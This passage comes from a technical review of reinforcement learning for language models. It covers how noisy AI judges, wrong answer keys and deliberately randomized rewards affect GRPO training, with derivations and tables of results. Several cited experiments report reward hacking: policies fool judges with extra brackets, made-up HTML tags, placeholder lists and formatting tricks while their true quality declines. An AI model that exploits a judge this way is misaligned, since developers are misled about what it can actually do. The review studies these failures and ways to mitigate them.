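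Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen on open-ended questions, with reward models that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. GPT-4o preferred the answers of the policy trained with the 85% model to those of the policy trained with the 75% model by a net margin of only 4%. The policy trained with the 65% model did much worse. However, reward models repeat their mistakes, so this experiment varies the amount of consistent error rather than judge noise.

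### What a KL penalty changes

Rad, Plesner and Lv all trained without a KL penalty. With one, random errors can lower the final result however long training lasts.

The derivation is simplest for a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Let $c(y)$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. With random errors, the expected reward for response $y$ is $\mathrm{FP} + J\,c(y)$. Training then maximizes

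$$\mathrm{FP} + J\,\mathbb{E}[c(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathrm{FP} + J\left(\mathbb{E}[c(y)] - \frac{\beta}{J}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The constant FP does not affect which policy is best, and neither does dividing the whole objective by a positive J. The best policy is therefore the same as with a perfect judge and a penalty coefficient of $\beta/J$. Halving J changes the best policy in the same way as doubling the penalty coefficient.

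The size of the loss follows from the standard result that the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the expected reward. The expected reward is higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones by $J$, so training multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the starting model succeeds 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and $\beta$ is 0.5, training with a perfect judge ($J = 1$) multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or 7.39, and the success rate ends at 64.9%. With a judge whose $J$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds by $e$, or 2.72, and the success rate ends at 40.5%. Further training with the noisy judge would not close the gap.

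How much this matters depends on $\beta$. With the value of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the same calculation gives a success rate above 99.9% even at a J of 0.5. Noise becomes a serious limit again if J is very low. At a J of 0.1, the policy would end at a success rate of about 75%.

Standard-deviation normalization makes the relation inexact, because noise changes $\sigma$ as well as J. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, noise increases $\sigma$, and the KL penalty has even more weight than $\beta/J$ implies. Rad and colleagues derive the corresponding equilibrium for GRPO. When J is positive, the share of bad responses settles between its starting value and zero, and it approaches zero only as $\beta$ does. By this result, the claim that noise affects only the speed of learning requires training without a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi give the same condition in their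 survey and add that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

### Why wrong answer keys are a different problem

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seem to contradict this view. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than with clean training, and 8.5 to 10.0% lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

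Other researchers had built the original dataset from the model's own mistakes and reported only small losses from training on it. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answer keys and removed the 16.4% of the data whose keys were actually correct, leaving 12,769 problems. Losses grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

A wrong answer key differs from a random error because it rewards the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives the wrong answer 12 30% of the time, and spreads the remaining 30% over other wrong answers. If the key is 12, every correct response fails and half the incorrect ones pass. The false negative rate is then 1, the false positive rate is 0.5, and J on this question is −0.5. As the policy learns to answer 12, the false positive rate rises and J approaches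 −1. Rad's equation predicts harm in this case too.

A question with flipped rewards also has a negative J while the flip lasts. But in the runs by Lv and colleagues, correctly graded questions outnumbered the flipped ones, and the flips rewarded every wrong answer alike. In the 150 steps they report, the policy saw at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems, so it had little chance to learn a particular wrong answer through repetition. Zhu and Kang went through their data three times, and the wrong answers in their keys were ones the model already tended to give. The policy earned 149% more reward during training on wrong keys than on correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation-bias loop. They also argue that random flips are a poor model of graders that apply fixed rules.

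The harm from wrong answer keys still depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with the policy's most common wrong answer out of 96 attempts. Qwen models kept improving on new problems even when almost all the keys were wrong. Llama models learned to earn high rewards during training but did worse on new problems.

Natural mistakes can be as damaging as artificial ones. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm that adjusts the reward for known error rates did not reliably help.

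AI judges can make the same kind of repeatable mistake. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with judges that predicted, at temperature zero, whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true reward peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Each judge had only one run, but the run with the smaller judge shows the same divergence between judge scores and true quality that Yang and colleagues found with medical rubrics.

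## The view that randomness in the reward protects training

If the reward keeps changing, a trick that fools the judge works only some of the time instead of at every step, so the policy may learn it more slowly or not at all. Several groups have therefore made rewards random on purpose, and some of their methods improve training. A judge's accidental noise is a different kind of randomness, and simple algebra shows that its effect is limited.

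### What zero-mean noise leaves unchanged

Take GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and write $g_i$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the direction that makes response $i$ more likely. Now add noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each reward. If the noise averages zero for every response, it adds this term to the update:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)\,g_i$$

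Here $\bar\varepsilon$ is the group's average noise. The term varies from step to step, but its expected value is zero, so the expected update is the same as without noise. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for Gaussian noise.

The result applies to exploits as much as to real improvements. For example, the judge that favors bulleted summaries gives the worse response P an average score of 7 and the better response Q an average of 6. In a group of just these two, P's centered reward averages +0.5 however noisy the judge is, so training still favors P on average, even though noise sometimes puts Q ahead.

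Any protection must therefore come from other effects of the noise. The noise adds variance, which makes the policy drift randomly. Normalization and clipping sometimes treat positive and negative noise differently, so its effect may not average out completely. The noise may also be larger for some responses than for others, and so disturb some kinds of learning more.

Normalization alone offers little protection against independent noise of equal size. In a large group, it shrinks every response's average advantage by the same factor, which slows the learning of exploits and real skills alike. Random yes-or-no errors also shrink the gap between good and bad responses. With a KL penalty, they act like a higher $\beta$, which restrains both good and bad changes.

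### Dropping part of the rubric

The best evidence for protection comes from Rubric Dropout, the method that Yang and colleagues developed after watching their policy exploit a medical judge. At each training step they leave out a random part of the rubric. The judge still grades all the criteria in one call, so the method costs no extra calls, but the reward counts only the criteria that remain:

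$$r_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, m_k\, v_{k,i}}{\sum_k w_k\, m_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_{k,i}$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, on that criterion for response $i$. The mask $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion stays and 0 if it drops out. The dropout fraction $f$ sets how many criteria drop out, though at least three always stay. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

All responses in a group share one mask, and the mask changes at the next step. If each response had its own mask, two identical responses could get very different scores, because one mask might keep the criteria they met while the other removed them. With a shared mask, responses that receive identical verdicts get identical scores. It also makes the denominator the same for the whole group, so GRPO's normalization cancels it.

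To see what dropout does to the update, let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the verdict on criterion $k$ for response $i$ minus the group's average verdict on that criterion. Before any normalization, the response's lead over its group is $u_i(m)=\sum_k m_k w_k \delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(m)] = (1-f)\,u_i(\mathbf{1}), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i(m)] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

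where $u_i(\mathbf{1})$ is the lead under the full rubric. Dropout scales every lead by the same factor on average, but the variance depends on what the lead rests on.

Suppose a response leads a large group by 4 points before dropout, and the dropout fraction is 50%. If the lead comes from one criterion of weight 4 that almost no other response meets, the lead is 4 on half the steps and 0 on the other half, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If it comes from four such criteria of weight 1, the mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is 1 and the lead is 0 on only one step in sixteen.

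Yang and colleagues reason that a superficial trick usually satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", while a better answer satisfies many. Dropout should therefore make the reward for the trick noisier, which should slow the model's learning of the trick more than its learning of better answers. They took the idea from neuron dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that no part comes to depend on another. They describe their argument as motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

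Normalization may explain part of the effect. The formulas describe the leads before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes with the mask. Suppose the responses in a large group differ on only two criteria, a shortcut with weight 4 and a piece of content with weight 1, and half the responses meet each, independently. Under the full rubric, the shortcut raises a response's advantage by 1.94 and the content raises it by 0.49. When dropout removes only the shortcut, the group's standard deviation falls and the content raises the advantage by 2. Averaged over all the masks at 50% dropout, the shortcut adds 0.99 and the content adds 0.62. The shortcut's contribution falls from four times the content's to 1.6 times, so the expected update changes. The shift would be smaller in a rubric of 30 criteria where none dominates. All the dropout runs used normalization, so this effect can't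 be separated from the effect of variance.

### What dropout achieved

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical rubrics, which average about 30 criteria, and science rubrics, which average about 27. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, as percentages. The late score is the reference judge's average score over steps 400 to 600. The last column gives the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected over the same steps.

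| Domain | Dropout | Peak reference score | Late reference score | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

The peak scores are nearly tied, so dropout did little to improve the policy's best performance. It mainly reduced the decline that followed, which was still large. On science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. A developer who could have stopped each run at its peak would have gained little from dropout, but finding the peak requires the expensive reference judge.

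Results at step 600 suggest that dropout improved the responses and didn't only lower their scores from the training judge. With 50% dropout, the training judge accepted slightly fewer science criteria (88.3%, compared with 89.5% without dropout), but the reference judge accepted more (53.4%, compared with 46.0%). The largest improvements were on criteria requiring comparisons, limitations and impact. Without dropout, science responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

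The benefit depends on how many of the rubric's criteria are kept. In medicine, dropping 20% to 50% of them gave scores of 28.5 to 30.1 late in training, compared with 28.2 without dropout. At 60% the score fell to 27.7, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. The opposite strategy, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's responses, scored even lower, at 27.0. A policy that is learning a shortcut uses it in only some responses, so this strategy may give more weight to the criterion the shortcut exploits.

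Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria all reward good organization, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, so the requirement is removed 50% of the time. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons at 50% dropout, Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 1.5 to 2.2 points on science and 0.8 to 2.8 points on medicine.

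Almost every setting had only one run, which makes small gains unreliable. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine with ordinary 50% dropout gave late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout scored 23.2. Block Dropout's 2.8-point advantage in this setting comes from comparing the later run of each method, whereas the earlier runs favored ordinary dropout by 1.1 points. If runs of the larger model vary as much, luck could explain its 1.9-point gain on medicine. The 7-point gain on science is harder to attribute to luck, and at every model size at least one dropout fraction improved the late score in both domains. The advantage of 50% dropout also persisted when the researchers extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the data.

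### Adding noise to coarse rewards

Other researchers add noise directly to the reward, for reasons that have little to do with exploitation. Wei and colleagues wanted to help policies learn from rule-based rewards, which take so few values that in many groups every answer earns the same reward and the policy learns nothing. Their method, ReDit, adds a small random number to each reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In the main experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.03, while a right answer typically earned 1 point more than a wrong one.

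They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and a related vision model on geometry problems with diagrams.

| Test accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.91 | 39.00 | 40.43 |
| GRPO | 89.07 | 48.01 | 43.10 |
| GRPO with Gaussian noise | 90.76 | 52.55 | 44.67 |

The policy did better after 1,000 steps with noise than ordinary GRPO did after 9,000. Four models from the Llama and Mistral families also learned faster on GSM8K. More noise helped up to a point, but ten times the standard amount lowered accuracy.

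The reason for the gain is unclear. Wei and colleagues cite a theorem in which a lower bound on training time falls as the variance of the rewards rises. But the variance in that theorem measures how far the reward separates one response from another, which independent noise doesn't do, and a fall in a lower bound doesn't show that training gets faster. Noise has a more direct effect when every response in a group gets the same reward. GRPO then divides the noise by its own standard deviation, so the policy gets a full-sized update in a random direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because ReDit helped about as much with Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 86.13% to 87.69%.

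In an experiment more relevant to AI judges, Wei and colleagues replaced the rule-based reward with a reward model that gives any score between 0 and 1. Adding noise to those scores had no discernible effect on training speed or final accuracy. An AI judge's graded scores rarely tie exactly, so few groups of answers would have identical scores for added noise to separate. ReDit's noise is also far too small to rank a wrong answer above a right one, which a judge's noise can do.

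In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with larger Gaussian noise, which they added to the reward early in training and reduced steadily to zero. In one task, a robot must push a block to a target and earns a reward only if the block arrives. Without noise, the standard algorithms PPO and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) never learned the task, and their final policies had an average return of 0. With noise, the average returns were 40.3 for PPO and 75.6 for SAC. When the reward instead measured the block's distance from the target at every moment, noise produced smaller gains, from 12.4 to 17.4 for PPO and from 13.4 to 18.1 for SAC.

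Ma and colleagues tested nine tasks with both kinds of reward, using five random seeds, and adding noise improved on both algorithms in every test. They also prove that one training step on noisy targets makes a network's outputs more varied without changing their expected average. The added variety helps a robot find, by chance, a goal it would otherwise never reach. Ma and colleagues expect the method to work poorly when rewards are extremely rare or tasks are extremely long, because random movement then rarely helps.

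Finding more ways to earn the reward helps in these tasks because the reward correctly identifies success. Under a flawed judge, a policy that explores more may also find the judge's weaknesses sooner, so better exploration doesn't imply protection.

### Do noisy rewards lead to flatter solutions?

A more theoretical argument for protection comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from labeled examples. Noise in the labels can steer training toward flat solutions, where a small change in the parameters barely changes the result. If exploits tend to be sharp and good behavior flat, noise would favor good behavior.

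A model with two parameters shows the effect. Its output is the product $ab$, and the correct label is 1. Any $a$ and $b$ whose product is 1 fit the label, but $a=b=1$ is flatter than $a=2$, $b=0.5$, where a small change in $b$ moves the output twice as much. Suppose each step uses a noisy label $1+\varepsilon$, which gives an error of $e = 1+\varepsilon-ab$. Gradient descent on the squared error changes $a$ to $a+\eta e b$ and $b$ to $b+\eta e a$. Multiplying out gives

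$$a^2-b^2 \;\longrightarrow\; (1-\eta^2e^2)\,(a^2-b^2)$$

With a clean label, the error $e$ goes to zero once the model fits, and the parameters stop wherever they are. A noisy label keeps $e$ fluctuating around zero. As long as the steps are small, every nonzero error, positive or negative, brings $a^2$ and $b^2$ closer together, so the model drifts toward $a=b=1$.

The argument doesn't transfer easily to a noisy judge. In reinforcement learning, reward noise multiplies the gradient of the policy's log-probability. For a policy that chooses between a good and a bad response, as in Rad and colleagues' model, the average squared size of that gradient is $u(1-u)$, where $u$ is the share of bad responses. This is 0.25 when the two are equally common and about 0.01 when either makes up 99% of responses. Noise therefore disturbs a policy least when it nearly always does the same thing, whether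 that is answering well or using an exploit.

Flatness itself may still be worth seeking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do so directly, without adding noise. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the steepness of the objective:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

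Here $J(\phi)$ is the policy's expected reward, not Youden's J, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They reason that two nearly identical responses should have nearly the same true quality, so a judge that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. Flat solutions contain fewer such pairs, so the judge should be more accurate at those solutions.

To test this, they trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

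| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based reward, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a penalty, the policy fooled the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The gradient norm, a measure of steepness, rose as the policy began exploiting the judge. The smaller policy's results are averages over three runs.

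These gains are larger than any in the dropout experiments, but they come from calculating the steepness and penalizing it. Ackermann and colleagues note that ordinary gradient descent already favors flatter regions slightly. That wasn't enough to save the unpenalized 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Their theory assumes continuous actions and a true quality that changes smoothly, which is doubtful in arithmetic, where one wrong digit makes an answer wrong. They also warn that the penalty could steer a policy toward an exploit if the judge rewards that exploit across a broad, flat region. A judge that adds two points to every response with a bulleted summary might create such a region.

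### Why random rewards can raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. They reported that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a Youden's J of 0, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no trend in either direction. Researchers have offered three main explanations for the gain.

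Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to clipping. With the usual clipping setting, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by 20% in one update. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random updates would then strengthen what the model already tends to do. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the argument, the tendency that helps Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in the style of computer code.

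Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this explanation on the same model and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But they also prove that advantages from random rewards average zero even after normalization, so the ordinary part tends to cancel over many steps, while a small correction that always favors common tokens could still add up. Their training runs are stronger evidence, because accuracy often improved with clipping turned off and sometimes declined with it on. Without clipping, the accuracy of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed after its gradients exploded.

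Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of 16 responses are correct, a perfect reward gives the correct ones a total centered reward of $n(16-n)/16$, and a random reward gives them zero on average. The loss is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This helps explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve, since the formula still gives a loss for them. It also gives a loss of 1.75 when 2 responses are correct, yet weak models gain least.

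The third explanation is contamination. Gupta and Joshi cite figures showing that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes even the small gains from random rewards on fresh problems to the model learning the answer format. But contamination can't explain every case. In *Mirage or Method?*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6% on a set of operation puzzles that showed no sign of contamination, while correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. On a broad set of reasoning tasks, random rewards lowered the same model's accuracy from 45.2% to 32.7%.

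The newest experiments suggest that training with random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't reliably use. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same stored responses to newly generated arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the responses came from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Since both versions learned from the same responses and rewards, the difference in their gains must come from the models themselves.

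Gains varied enormously between runs. Each comparison used 16 runs, and in the group with an average gain of 4.5 points, the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, accounting for more than nine-tenths of the group's total gain. One would expect this if random updates have no preferred direction but occasionally push a model into a way of working that it has already learned.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run ever exceeded 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, but it can prompt the model to use mathematics it has already learned.

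Some critics doubt that the gains mean much. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and others in which random rewards didn't reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the score it got before training when given a few worked examples in the prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves say that the gains needn't reflect real improvements in capability and often fail to appear in Llama and OLMo models. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question.

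Whatever the cause, this isn't protection from exploitation. A purely random reward has the same average for every response, so there is no judge to exploit. The results matter here mainly because they add to the doubts about experiments on Qwen models, where a good mathematics score after training with a noisy judge doesn't show that the noise improved the judge's signal.

### Randomness by design and noise by accident

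The methods differ from judge noise in ways that affect whether their results carry over.

| Source of randomness | How it affects a group | Size | Flaws in the reward to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Same mask for all responses | Set by the developer | Yes |
| ReDit | Separate noise for each response | Tiny next to right versus wrong | Few, in the main tests |
| Random Reward Perturbation | No groups; noise at each action | Shrinks to zero | None intended |
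| Random rewards | Separate for each response | The whole reward | None |
| An AI judge called separately for each response | Separate noise for each response | Depends on judge and task | Yes |

Only Rubric Dropout reduced exploitation by making the reward random, but its randomness is the least like a judge's. Suppose a judge flips its verdict on a criterion of weight 4 in 10% of calls. The flips add noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 to every response's score, even if the response has no lead over its group on that criterion. The noise is as large for a response that is better in many small ways as for one that relies on a trick. Dropout changes a response's lead only through the criteria on which the response differs from its group, and it never separates two responses with identical verdicts.

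A judge's noise would resemble dropout if the judge overlooked the same criterion in every response of a group and then a different one at the next step. But when each response is scored in a separate call, nothing makes the judge overlook the same criterion throughout the group. The closest tests of judge-like noise are ReDit's experiment with graded scores, where the noise had no visible effect, and the runs with random rewards, where the noise sometimes brought out abilities the model already had. Neither tested whether a policy exploits a noisy judge less than a consistent one.

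## The view that judge noise damages group-relative training

Critics argue that GRPO is especially sensitive to judge noise. It turns the score differences in each small group into advantages of a standard size, so random differences count as much as real ones. Random errors may still average out over many groups. The critics' case therefore depends on how large the random part of each update is, and on whether it harms the policy in a way that further training doesn't undo.

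### Which noise cancels out

Subtracting the group mean removes an error only if the error adds the same amount to every score. A judge that grades each response in a separate call makes separate errors, the kind that Plesner and colleagues found more harmful than flips shared by a whole group.

Noise from a random draw shared by a whole group can remain after the group mean is subtracted. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books or music in reply to requests on Reddit. Usually several people had answered each request, mostly with different titles. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of those people at random and rewards all eight of the policy's lists for including the titles that person named. A list of quiet dramas may score well against one person's titles and badly against another's, so the choice of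 person changes how the lists score relative to each other, and subtracting the mean doesn't remove that effect. On the film data, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. A judge that graded each group by one randomly chosen criterion would create similar noise, and Rubric Dropout does something like this on purpose.

Li, Jiang and colleagues removed the draw by crediting a list for any title that anyone had named. The policy then matched Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step performance in only 25 to 53% as many steps. When they trained both methods until neither improved, the final scores were usually close. This noise mostly made training take longer, which fits the view that random errors only slow learning.

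### How much of the spread is real

Suppose the true quality of the responses in a group has a standard deviation of $s$, and the judge noise has a standard deviation of $t$. If the two are independent, their variances add, and the share of the reward variance that is signal is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}$$

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations. They estimated the noise in each part of the reward from a language model at about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale. The table shows how that much noise affects large groups with different spreads of true quality, assuming both quality and noise are normally distributed.

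| Spread of true quality ($s$) | Signal share of variance | Correlation of advantage with quality | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.89 | 15% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.45 | 35% |
| 0.025 | 6% | 0.24 | 42% |

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the squared advantages average 1 in every group whose rewards aren't all equal. A group in which 6% of the variance is signal therefore affects the policy as strongly as a group in which all of it is. With a quality spread of 0.05, quality affects the advantages on average 45% as much as it would with a noise-free judge, and the rest of the update is random.

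Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam compared only two presentations at a time, so the better-scoring one always got an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether their scores differed by 0.5 or by 0.001. When two presentations were equally good, noise in their scores still produced a full-sized update in a random direction. A 200-step run improved the model, but a 1,000-step run collapsed, which they attribute to the policy drifting without a KL penalty. They didn't test whether judge noise contributed to the drift.

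To limit the noise, they combined three judge-based scores with three nearly deterministic checks, and they calculate that noise in the total is about 0.03. Part of that reduction doesn't help, because the deterministic checks carry half the weight and so halve both the noise from the judge-based scores and any real differences those scores detect. The rest helps because the errors in the three separate judgments partly cancel. If responses differ by the same amount on all three, with a spread of 0.05, the signal share rises from 20% to 42%.

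### Chance rejections among good responses

A single chance rejection can produce a large update, as the earlier example of 16 correct responses showed. In a group of eight equally good responses, the rejected one gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven get +0.38. In a group split evenly between good and bad responses, a perfect judge gives each good response an advantage of +1 and each bad one −1. The mistaken rejection therefore pushes harder against a good response than a correct rejection pushes against a bad one in the evenly split group.

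Such groups are common even with an accurate judge. If each call has a 4% chance of error, the probability of at least one rejection among eight good responses is

$$1-0.96^8 = 0.28$$

The problem grows as the policy improves, because real failures become rare while chance rejections don't. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, filters out groups whose rewards are all the same, as Gupta and Joshi describe. This safeguard misses a group with one chance rejection, because that group contains two different rewards.

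A policy might answer 90% of prompts well every time and give a mixture of good and bad responses to the other 10%. With a perfect judge, only the mixed groups pass the filter. A judge with a 4% error rate wrongly rejects some good responses, which lets through another quarter of all groups. About 71% of the groups that pass then contain no real difference between responses. If the software replaces discarded groups with new ones to fill each batch, as DAPO's does, most of the batch is noise. The filter would remove even fewer groups if the judge gave graded scores, because those rarely tie.

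Chance rejections still cancel on average, but they use up updates that could have gone to real differences.

### One bad score can hide the other differences

Judges sometimes produce a score far from the rest. For instance, a judge's answer may be cut off before the verdict, and the software may record a zero. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) worked out how one such score affects a group of $G$ responses in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. As the outlying reward moves further away, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, and every other advantage approaches $1/\sqrt{G-1}$ with the opposite sign. For eight responses, these limits are 2.65 and 0.38. The advantages of the seven correctly scored responses therefore approach the same value, however much the responses differ in quality.

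A bounded scoring scale limits this effect but doesn't eliminate it. If eight responses score 8.5, 8, 7.5, 7, 7, 6.5, 6 and 5.5, the advantages of the best and worst differ by 3.2. If noise turns one of the 7s into a zero, the standard deviation rises from 0.94 to 2.50 and that difference shrinks to 1.2. The response that scored 6.5, previously below average, now gets a positive advantage.

Li, Tian and colleagues also show that a more robust center, such as the median, isn't enough by itself. If the divisor grows with the outlier, the differences between the other scores shrink, and if the divisor stays fixed, the outlier gets a very large advantage. Their method therefore caps each score's distance from the center. The cap would help little with a judge whose noise is small and regular, since none of its scores is extreme.

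### Reward variance as a guide to useful prompts

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied agents that solve puzzles, answer questions and shop on simulated websites. They found that training could produce template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning sounds varied but no longer depends on the problem. They attribute this to prompts on which all responses earn similar rewards. On those prompts, the KL penalty and a term that encourages varied output can outweigh the reward, and both act the same way regardless of the prompt.

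Their first mathematical result limits the average gradient $g(x)$ that the reward produces on a prompt $x$:

$$\|g(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{RV}(x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

Here $\mathrm{RV}(x)$ is the variance of the rewards on that prompt. When the advantage is just the reward minus its mean, the gradient must be small if the rewards barely differ. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which sets the variance to 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal. Prompts whose rewards barely differ therefore no longer get a smaller gradient automatically.

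The second result limits the ratio between the average gradient and its random fluctuation in a group of $G$ responses:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(x) \le \sqrt{G}\;\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{RV}(x)}}{t}$$

This bound is a weak test for noise because the reward variance includes the noise. If eight responses are equally good, all the variance is noise and the bound is 2.83, although the true ratio is zero. The proof can yield a tighter limit of $\sqrt{G}\,s/t$, because noise that averages zero adds nothing to the average gradient, so only the spread of true quality belongs in the numerator. For eight responses with $s = 0.05$ and $t = 0.10$, this limit is 1.41, while the published bound is 3.16.

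Wang and colleagues tested the practical value of reward variance on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. They sorted prompts by variance and trained a separate 3-billion-parameter model on each quarter. The model trained on the highest-variance quarter reached a success rate of 21.1%, the next 19.5%, and the two lowest about 11%. They then built a filter that keeps only the highest-variance prompts. With GRPO, the filter raised peak success on three of four tasks by 1.2 to 9.0 points and lowered it by 3.0 points on the fourth. With Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the changes ranged from −0.4 to +1.4 points. Dr. GRPO should gain less from the filter because it already gives low-variance prompts small updates, but its much lower starting score on one task complicates the comparison.

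The rewards in these experiments came from rules and game outcomes, so differences in reward mostly reflected real differences in performance. Wang and colleagues tested less reliable rewards by varying the randomness in FrozenLake, a game in which the agent can slip in an unintended direction. The filter kept a clear advantage when up to 50% of the movement was random, but lost it at 80 to 100%, because high variance then mostly reflected luck.

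A noisy judge could cause the same failure. With $t = 0.10$, a group of eight equally good responses has a measured variance of about 0.010, give or take 0.005. For a group whose quality spread is 0.05, the measured variance is about 0.0125, give or take 0.007, so a variance filter can hardly distinguish the two groups. If the judge is noisier on some prompts than on others, the filter will favor the prompts that the judge grades least reliably.

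When Wang and colleagues kept every prompt but trained only on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%. It reached 23.6% when they filtered prompts instead. They explain that picking the extremes amplifies noise when a prompt has little real variation.

### Dropping the division

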